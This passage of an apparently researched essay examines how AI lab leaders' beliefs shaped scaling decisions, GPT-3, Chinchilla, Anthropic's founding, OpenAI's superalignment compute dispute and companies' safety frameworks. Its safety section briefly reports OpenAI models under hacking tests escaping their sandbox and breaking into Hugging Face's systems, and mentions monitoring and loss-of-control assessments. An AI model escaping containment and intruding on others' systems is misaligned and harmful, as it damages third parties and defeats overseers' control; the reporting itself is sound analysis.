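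The companies studied also differ from frontier labs in age and ownership. Quigley and Hambrick included only industries that had at least four sizeable public companies for ten consecutive years. Naaman and Sun say that nobody knows whether their findings hold for smaller, private or foreign companies. Results from American public companies do not even apply to large companies in other rich countries. In a study of 15 countries, Crossland and Hambrick found a CEO effect on return on assets of 15.5% in the United States and 6.3% in Japan. They attributed the gap to differences in how much discretion managers have.

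A CEO effect of 15% describes differences between companies, not the share of decisions that chief executives make. If every leader in an industry held the same belief about what would work, that belief could determine every laboratory's research agenda and the CEO effect would still be zero, because the analysis would count the shared choice as an effect of the industry or the year. This matters in a field with a handful of laboratories whose leaders read the same papers and hire one another's staff.

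Leaders may matter more in AI labs than in the average company. The Danish hospital study found larger effects in growing companies that depend on skilled people. *When do leaders matter?*, a study of organisations in a single industry, found that the CEO effect depended on who owned and monitored them, and some AI labs have unusual owners. In Dessein and Santos's theoretical model, from *Managerial Style and Attention*, managers in complex environments direct their limited attention in ways that amplify small initial differences in expertise, so similar managers can run their companies very differently. If AI research works like that, an average from retailers and manufacturers would understate how far two labs could diverge because of their leaders.

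## DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta's laboratory, 2010–2022: founding beliefs and the decision to scale

In May 2020 OpenAI published its work on GPT-3, a language model ten times as large as any earlier one of its type. Google's DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory could read the same research as OpenAI, and their parent companies had far more money, but neither had tried to build such a model. This is one of the clearest of the rare cases in which AI laboratories saw the same evidence and made different choices.

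Several of OpenAI's leading researchers believed in scaling, which means improving AI models mainly by using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That belief best explains why OpenAI scaled up before other laboratories. It explains less about the next two years, because most other large laboratories built similar models once GPT-3 worked.

### What the founders set out to build

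Demis Hassabis was a chess prodigy who became a video game designer. Programming game characters convinced him that nobody would reach powerful AI by writing rules, so he took a doctorate in neuroscience to study how the brain produces intelligence. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes Legg as the founder with the boldest opinions. Legg popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and introduced Hassabis to people who expected machines to surpass humans. The founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through these people. Suleyman cared more about practical problems, such as the pagers nurses used.

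DeepMind put its money into reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Games suited this method because the score serves as the reward and a program can play as often as its computers allow. In December 2013 DeepMind showed researchers a system that had learned to play Atari games. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, became far better than any human at the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself.

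The founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, after a bidding contest in which Facebook offered more. According to *Book review*, another discussion of Mallaby's history, Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. His refusal of the higher offer is fairly good evidence that he meant what he said about AI, although Google had also credibly promised enough computers. Hassabis also negotiated some independence from Google.

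Elon Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind. He did not trust Google with such a powerful technology, and he had quarrelled with its co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit rival. They promised to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. Musk later sued over this promise.

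The wish for a counterweight to Google explains why OpenAI existed better than it explains what OpenAI worked on. Similarly, Peter McColough's "architecture of information" explains why Xerox had a laboratory in Palo Alto better than it explains what the laboratory worked on. In its early years, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to play a video game and control a robot hand, and language models were one project among several. Sam (2026), who writes a critical newsletter, argues in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* that many early technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had an almost religious belief that AI would outgrow human control. In this account, they transferred the belief to language models after their first approach failed. If so, the fear of AI did not determine which kind of AI they built.

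OpenAI and DeepMind regarded engineering differently. Mallaby writes that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, loved the respect OpenAI gave engineers, while Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, an image recognition program, to DeepMind's own AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) attributes the analysis to Dario Amodei, who later led the work on GPT-3, and his colleague Hernandez. Amodei was drawing attention to computation two years before GPT-3, when OpenAI had little to sell.

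In December 2013, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, hired Yann LeCun, who had helped invent modern neural networks, to start its AI laboratory. He kept his university post. He wanted the laboratory to publish its research and share its code, and he saw no imminent danger in doing so. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligent machines would have no urge to dominate people unless somebody gave them one.

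LeCun also had a theory of how machines would learn, which he explained by comparing intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from raw, unlabelled data. Learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning, on which DeepMind had staked its future, was only the cherry on top. GPT-3 learned by predicting raw text, a form of unsupervised learning, so LeCun's theory could have led Facebook to build such a model first.

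### The scaling law of 2020

The main published argument for building GPT-3 came from OpenAI itself, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020). The paper measured how a language model improves as it grows. Such a model reads a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers calculate its loss, a measure of how poor its predictions are, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over many tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

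Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When a model had enough data and training, its loss L depended on its number of parameters N as follows:

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant that they estimated from the results. It cancels out when one model is compared with another, so the ratio of their sizes is enough to predict the improvement. For a model with ten times as many parameters:

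10^−0.076 = 0.84, or a loss about 16% lower

GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 117 times as many:

117^−0.076 = 0.70, or a loss about 30% lower

If the smaller model typically gave the correct token a probability of one in ten, cutting its loss by 30%, from 2.3 to 1.6, would raise that probability to one in five.

The actual improvement was probably a little smaller. The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But Gwern appears to have measured the first figure in bits (base-2 logarithms) and the second in natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. Some shortfall is unsurprising, because the formula assumes that training continues until the model stops improving, and OpenAI stopped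 training GPT-3 earlier to save computation.

The law was encouraging because the improvement was so regular, but it also showed that large improvements would require much larger models. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar law for computation, in which using ten times as much computation as efficiently as possible lowers the loss by about 11%.

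### Why GPT-3 was still a gamble

Even someone who accepted every measurement in the paper had reasons to hesitate to scale up. GPT-3 would be more than 100 times larger than any model Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and they wrote that the trends must eventually level off and estimated where. Their method of efficient training added so little data as models grew that, at some size, the predicted loss would be lower than that amount of data could support. Two of their laws would then contradict each other, so at least one would have to fail.

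"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that its laws might break down at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train GPT-3, which is within the range where its own researchers thought the laws might break down.

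It was also unclear whether a lower loss would lead to better results on useful tasks, and Kaplan and colleagues said that researchers still needed to find out. OpenAI hoped that a large enough model would learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in its prompt, without further training. But GPT-2 had answered only 4% of questions correctly in this way on a test called Natural Questions.

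*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, therefore called it a hypothesis that this ability would grow with size. The largest comparable models from other companies had 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion parameters. Gwern, who sympathised with scaling, had thought their results showed improvement starting to slow.

Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, which was small for Google but large for a research experiment. A programming error had left material from some of the tests used to evaluate the model in its training data. When Brown and colleagues found it, retraining would have cost too much, so they dropped several tests from the paper.

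OpenAI's gamble on scale succeeded. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 29.9% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark. It could also translate, unscramble words and do simple arithmetic, although it still did badly on some tests of reading and inference.

Baidu's experience also suggests that evidence alone was not enough to make a lab build such a model. Researchers at the Chinese company had published similar scaling laws in 2017, more than two years before OpenAI, but Baidu did not go on to build anything like GPT-3. The Baidu paper found that data should grow faster than model size, while Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite. A reader of both papers in early 2020 could reasonably have waited for someone to resolve the disagreement.

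### Who believed in it

Brown and colleagues listed what each of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors had contributed. They described Sutskever as "an early advocate for scaling" such models, credited Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would continue to improve, and wrote that Amodei had "designed and led the research". Altman, who became chief executive in 2019, is not an author of this paper or the one on scaling laws.

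This record partly conflicts with a popular recent portrait of the three best-known leaders. In *How to think about the AI gods*, a summary of the journalist Kevin Roose's interviews and his book *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), VandeHei (2026) attributes to Altman an "unshakable belief in limitless scaling" and calls Hassabis "deeply skeptical of the scaling laws Sam and Dario rode to power". The papers support this portrait of Amodei, but they suggest that Altman mainly contributed by funding an idea his researchers already held. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company to take investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Altman's role therefore resembles that of Mervin Kelly, the Bell Labs director who hired William Shockley and then found money for Shockley's plans.

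Hassabis has confirmed that he had doubts and gave Mallaby two reasons for them, which appear in *The Infinity Machine*, UX Magazine's extract from Mallaby's book. He had thought that a machine needed some direct experience of the world to understand words, and he now thinks that language models acquire this second-hand from the people who wrote the text. He had also thought that the range of possible human behaviour was almost infinite. Hassabis gave this explanation years later, but people seldom invent mistakes of this kind to make themselves look good.

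In a 2020 essay, Gwern attributed to DeepMind a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers must find the right algorithm for each function of the brain and can then scale it up. This fits DeepMind's record better than "deeply skeptical" does, since AlphaGo Zero had been one of the most computation-intensive programs in the world. Hassabis doubted that scaling up language models would be enough, but he was willing to use enormous amounts of computation once he trusted a method.

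Gwern was an outsider, however, and inferred DeepMind's beliefs largely from its projects, so using those beliefs to explain the same projects would be circular. Hassabis's later admission provides separate evidence of what he believed.

In October 2020, LeCun wrote on Facebook that people had unrealistic expectations of what models like GPT-3 could do. He thought a system trained only on text would learn little about how the world works. But his opinion may not have decided what his laboratory did, because he had handed over management of Facebook's AI research in 2018, when he became the company's chief AI scientist.

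Many histories of this period depend heavily on what the labs' leaders say about themselves. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Dwarkesh Patel's *The Scaling Era* (2025) is an oral history of people at the centre of power, whereas oral histories have traditionally recorded people outside it, according to American Affairs. Karen Hao interviewed a broader range of people, including scientists and entry-level workers as well as OpenAI's leaders, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Writers who build a book around a few famous men tend to conclude that those men made the important decisions. The list of contributions to GPT-3 is a useful corrective because OpenAI's researchers wrote it before anyone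 knew how valuable the credit would be.

### Computers, size and products

OpenAI may have scaled first mainly because of its circumstances rather than its leaders' beliefs. Access to computers is the easiest such explanation to test, and it seems weak, because the other companies also had large amounts of computing power. By OpenAI's estimate, DeepMind had already used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days to train AlphaGo Zero to play Go, half as much computation as GPT-3 took. Google had used 382 to train T5, its language model with 11 billion parameters. Facebook had used only 49 to train RoBERTa, its best-known language model, but it was one of the world's largest operators of data centres and could have used more.

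Of the three labs, only OpenAI lacked computers, and its belief in scaling seems to have led it to obtain them from Microsoft. Altman even argued that having less computation than its rivals kept OpenAI "small and focused".

OpenAI's small size is a better explanation. DeepMind could rely on Google's money and did not need to stake everything on one idea. OpenAI had no such patron at first, and Gwern pointed out that it could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's own methods, so it would have lost little by being wrong. This gave OpenAI a reason to gamble, but it does not explain why OpenAI gambled on scale when plenty of small AI companies chose other things. Large companies did not always hold back, either. Microsoft built the 17-billion-parameter model that held the size record before GPT-3.

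Existing products might also have made the others cautious. Gwern thought that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, was too focused on practical uses and built certain large models mainly to use them in Google Translate. A company that makes its money from a search engine also has good reason to worry about a chatbot that makes things up. But this better explains why Google was slow to release language models than why DeepMind did not train a large one. DeepMind had no search engine to protect, and it could have kept the model private.

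Mallaby blames Google's slowness on its size, internal power struggles and aversion to risk. Millicosm finds this too simple, because Google invented the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 and its rivals depend, and made its own AI chips. Millicosm instead blames Hassabis, who talked about building a superintelligence but never persuaded the rest of Google, and who directed DeepMind's effort to projects such as quantum chemistry. That judgement relies on hindsight, because in 2019 nobody knew that language models would overtake the alternatives. DeepMind's AlphaFold also later solved a famous problem in biology and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize.

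OpenAI's position therefore made a large gamble attractive, and its researchers' beliefs determined which gamble it took. The comparison cannot fully separate these two influences, since OpenAI's small size and willingness to take risks may have attracted people who already believed in scaling.

### The others follow, with the wrong recipe

Five months after GPT-3, Gwern noted that nobody else had published a model of the same type with more than 17 billion parameters. By early 2022 there were several. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, listed the largest, along with a new model of their own called Chinchilla:

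| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |

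DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021 in the paper *Scaling Language Models*. Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher was significantly more accurate than existing giant models on many tasks, especially questions about science and the humanities. DeepMind had changed direction with Hassabis still in charge, most likely because of GPT-3's success. The Gopher announcement came a year and a half after GPT-3's, but DeepMind probably decided to change direction sooner than that gap suggests, because a laboratory may finish training a model many months before it publishes anything.

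In May 2022, Meta released a model with 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3. It gave researchers access to the model itself and to a log of the problems its engineers had run into. LeCun's belief in open research had a more visible influence on how Meta released the model than his doubts had on the decision to build it.

Most of these companies also copied the mistake of using most of any extra computation for a larger model and relatively little for more data, as Kaplan and colleagues had advised. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of large models such as GPT-3. Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG then used about as many training tokens as GPT-3 or slightly fewer, even though they were larger.

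Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models to check the advice. With ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues' rule would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, which would be 3.2. They described the loss with a different formula, in which D is the number of training tokens:

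L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little training data. If a developer keeps adding parameters but hardly any data, the second term shrinks while the third stays almost the same.

The two groups reached different answers partly because they trained their models differently. Developers usually make large adjustments to a model early in training and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and treated measurements from the middle of long runs as if they came from short ones. This made short runs look worse than they would have been with schedules suited to their length. Hoffmann and colleagues think this error contributed to the conclusion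 that model size should grow faster than data. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to another difference. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions of words, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters.

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, OpenAI could have used GPT-3's computation to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which would probably have been better than GPT-3 and cheaper to run.

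The believers in scaling were therefore right that larger training runs would keep producing better models, but wrong about how best to carry them out. DeepMind, whose leader had doubted language models, corrected the mistake. Several companies had made it at the same time, so it is also an example of a shared belief that researchers cannot detect by comparing leaders.

### The split that produced Anthropic

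By then many of the people behind GPT-3 had left OpenAI. Amodei's departure became public in December 2020, and in 2021 he and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic with former colleagues including Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark. Six of the founders had co-written the GPT-3 paper, which had 31 authors, and four had co-written the scaling laws paper, which had ten.

Amodei said in 2023 that the group had believed that models would keep improving as developers put more computation into them, but that scaling alone would not make them safe, so developers also had to work on alignment. OpenAI's leaders also believed that more computation would keep improving models, so the split was not about whether to scale.

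According to VandeHei's summary of Roose, Amodei used to give new employees a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. He has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, pressed the United States to develop the bomb before Nazi Germany could, and later tried to restrain its use. VandeHei writes that Amodei deeply distrusts Altman and believes that he must build powerful AI before reckless people do.

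Documents from the time are much milder than Roose's account. When OpenAI announced the departure, it wrote that Amodei and his colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. When Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021, it promised to work on reliable and steerable AI systems. Neither company had any reason to make a quarrel public, so these statements do not refute Roose. But they suggest that disagreement about products played a part, along with safety and personal distrust. Leaving was only partly a sacrifice, since the founders gave up senior jobs at a successful laboratory but became part-owners of a new one.

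The split allows a rough comparison of OpenAI before and after a change in research leadership. OpenAI kept building larger language models after losing Amodei, who had led its research on GPT-3. Its belief in scaling no longer depended on him, perhaps because Sutskever and Altman had stayed, or because GPT-3 had by then convinced everyone else. Anthropic's founders also kept the belief. Millicosm notes that every model Anthropic has released is a language model, which is not true of any other major laboratory.

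### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot it had already built. Until then, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. OpenAI's leaders had foreseen that larger models would be more capable, but Millicosm thinks the historical record makes it clear that the company had no idea how popular ChatGPT would be.

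Within months of ChatGPT's release, Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, and then merged Google Brain into DeepMind under Hassabis. "This is wartime," he told Mallaby about five months after the release. He had once hoped that a single team of elite scientists would develop powerful AI carefully and out of public view. Now he had to compete in a business built on the kind of model he had doubted. Customers and investors were rewarding laboratories that trained large language models, so a leader no longer needed special conviction to approve one.

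## Which risks each AI lab chose to work on, 2021–2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies were building similar products by then, but put different amounts of effort into each danger. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to one problem and delivered little of it. Anthropic funded research that other labs considered unpromising or harmful.

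### OpenAI's 20 percent

Altman was worried about AI before he had an AI company to promote. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

OpenAI made its largest commitment to the risk of losing control of advanced AI on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced it in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They thought that AI far more capable than people could arrive within the decade, and that nobody knew how to control it. Developers were aligning models by having people judge their answers, which would stop working once people could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run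 it on enormous numbers of chips to align its successors. They would also train misaligned models on purpose, to test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, ten months later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. They said it drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. A later New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarised, put the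 team's share of compute at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

The promise was loose enough that OpenAI could deny breaking it. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding later purchases, over four years ending in July 2027. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. If OpenAI tripled its computing power, 5% of the original amount would be less than 2% of the new total.

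OpenAI also disputed who the computing power was for. In 2024 it told a group of US senators that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company. In the announcement, OpenAI had said that many teams would contribute, but to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety. It had listed work on the safety of existing products as separate, additional work.

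Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the attempt failed. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Several thought Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. If they are right, the priority the company gave the team's work depended on the position of one person who believed in it. Altman's early and apparently sincere fear of AI did not prevent the shortage.

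Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also had a different idea of how to make AI safe. In response to Leike's complaints, they wrote that OpenAI would rely on closely testing the models it was building and put less weight on theories about future ones. OpenAI's later spending fits this view. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI introduced monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that it increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it.

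That figure and the 2023 pledge are percentages of different things, so comparing them doesn't show which effort was larger. But OpenAI adopted the monitoring within weeks of a break-in, whereas it had refused chips to people who warned that one could happen. OpenAI probably spent the money because of the break-in, and its leaders' preference for testing real models helps explain why it chose monitoring.

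### Anthropic and Google DeepMind look inside their models

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI believing that scaling alone would not make models safe, and from 2021 they funded research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In May 2024 their researchers identified millions of patterns of activity in one Claude model that corresponded to recognisable ideas. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

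Google DeepMind used the same main tool, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. It released a large set of them for other researchers in 2024. In March 2025 its interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and gave work on them lower priority. That same month, Anthropic's researchers published work using a closely related tool to trace how Claude reached its answers.

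In this small comparison, DeepMind and Anthropic had the same evidence but chose differently. But the researchers who ran DeepMind's experiments made the change, and nothing suggests that Hassabis's worldview had much influence on their decision. Amodei had publicly set a target for interpretability, which would have made it harder for Anthropic to move away from that work.

### What the safety frameworks list

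A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table below lists the risks that each framework covers, according to METR, alongside what the company's leaders had said and what the company paid for. Most of the leaders' statements come from Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, a guide to the essays and proposals that AI executives published in July 2026. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

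| Company | Leader's statement | Research funded | Risks listed, December 2025 | Left out or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei, July 2026: governments should require safety testing | Interpretability, alignment, model welfare | CBRN, automated AI research, cyber operations | Manipulation; misalignment as a separate risk |
| OpenAI | Altman, summer 2026: government should hold the tools for slowing AI | Superalignment (2023–24), monitoring, grants to outside researchers | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Persuasion, dropped in April 2025 |
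| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, July 2026: a new body should test models before release | Alignment, interpretability | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Unlawful discrimination, which Nvidia lists |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, July 2026: a few companies and governments could control the future | Open research until 2025, then mainly large models for products | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological | Automated AI research, loss of control |
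| Microsoft | Suleyman, September 2026: AI that believes it is conscious may be uncontrollable | Its own large models, security testing | CBRN, cyber, advanced autonomy | Manipulation; AI that seems conscious |
| xAI | Musk, July 2023: a sufficiently curious AI would want humanity to survive | Little published safety research | Malicious use (including CBRN and cyber), loss of control | Automated AI research, manipulation |
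| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, July 2024: DeepSeek will keep its models open | Safety tests of its R1 model | No framework | – |
| Moonshot | Company statement, October 2026: its open models should not advance the frontier of hacking | Removal of hacking material from training | No framework | – |

Several of these lists have changed since. Anthropic updated its policy from version 2.2 to version 3.4 in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August.

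Some leaders' main worries are missing from their companies' risk frameworks. Zuckerberg fears that a handful of gatekeepers will control AI, but neither Meta's framework nor the other companies' frameworks cover concentrated power. Microsoft's framework also omits Suleyman's chief public concern. A company can only test a model for something it can measure, and nobody has a benchmark for whether a model will help a few people gain too much power.

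The labs disagreed most clearly about persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked a model's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI removed this category in April 2025, saying that its usage rules for customers were a better way to deal with the problem. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies could read the same studies of how persuasive chatbots were, and both sold chatbots to the public, so neither the evidence nor the type of business explains the difference well. The beliefs of whoever drafted the frameworks might explain it, but those people were not necessarily the chief executives.

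In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models, but he founded xAI the same month. He argued that the safest AI was a curious one that sought the truth, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. On this theory, making a better model is itself safety work, which may be why xAI published so little separate research on alignment. Its framework does list loss of control, and METR notes that it relies more heavily than most on numerical test scores. In January 2026 regulators in several countries investigated xAI because its chatbot, Grok, was making sexualised images of real people on request. METR's summary of xAI's framework does not mention this sort of harm. METR lists child sexual exploitation in only one framework, that of Cohere, a much smaller company that sells to businesses.

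### What the counts miss

Written lists are a fairly poor measure of a lab's risk priorities, because they show which dangers a company names but not how many people work on each. Anthropic's list in December 2025 did not include misalignment as a separate risk, although few companies had published more about misalignment. Moonshot had no list when it removed hacking material from its training data.

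Counts of published papers leave out private research and the work that goes into unglamorous safeguards, such as systems that scan millions of an agent's actions and flag suspicious ones.

Staff numbers are less solid than they look, because they depend on what a company calls a team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI set up the team in September 2024, disbanded it early in 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Employees may also carry on with the same work after a reorganisation. After the superalignment team ended, Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI would fold it into its broader research.

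Departures of safety staff are harder to dismiss as evidence. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including co-founder John Schulman. In 2026 the heads of safety systems and ethics both left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). But sales and operations executives were leaving at the same time, and one of Axios's sources described the changes as an overdue removal of weak managers.

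The share of computing power devoted to safety would be the best measure, because it shows what a lab gives up for safety. Companies rarely publish this figure, and the superalignment dispute shows how much it depends on the total used to calculate it. Companies also have to decide what counts as safety, and one that wants to report a large share can include work that also has commercial uses. For example, interpretability can help engineers fix a product, and training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

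Labs' grants to outsiders are easier to trace than their internal spending. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. That is a large sum for academics, but too small to show much about how OpenAI divides its own chips.

### Meta changes direction

In 2025 Meta changed the leadership of its AI research while Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholders' votes, remained chief executive. Because control of the company stayed the same, the new leader's contribution should be easier to see.

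At the beginning of 2025, Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and still doubted both language models and the danger of AI taking over. In April Meta released another language model, Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Zuckerberg put Meta's AI groups into a new division under Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and LeCun then reported to Wang.

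Wang and Zuckerberg recruited a small group from rival labs to build the largest models, reportedly offering some of the highest pay in the industry. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, many of them in the research lab LeCun had founded, but spared the new group. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company that would develop "world models", systems that learn from video and other sensory data how the physical world behaves.

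The research agenda changed within about six months of Wang's arrival, but Zuckerberg had hired Wang because he wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Comparing Wang with LeCun therefore mainly shows the influence of Zuckerberg, who ran the company throughout. Despite his title and fame, LeCun had held his convictions for years without persuading Zuckerberg to commit the company to them.

The change of leader is a better test for risk priorities, because Wang and LeCun disagreed about the dangers of AI and Wang had made his view public before he joined Meta. In March 2025 Wang, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and warned that its developers could lose control of it. If the head of research decides which dangers a company takes seriously, Meta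 should have paid more attention to loss of control under Wang.

Meta was slow to broaden the risks it worked on. In December 2025, METR's comparison still showed Meta's framework, from that February, covering only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, METR began a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers, according to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*. When Meta released Muse Spark, the first large model from Wang's division, in April 2026, it reported testing the model for loss of control.

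One would expect this from Wang's views, but a California law could also explain it. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Meta would have had to address that risk under LeCun too. Its models had also become more capable, which gave anyone in charge more reason to test them.

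Meta also became less open. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that publishing model weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model, would make AI safer. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and the company did not publish the weights of Muse Spark. In July 2026 he still presented widely available AI as a protection against control by a few companies. His stated worldview had hardly changed, but he now applied it to access to Meta's products rather than to its model weights, which was also better for Meta's business.

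### Whether to protect a model's welfare

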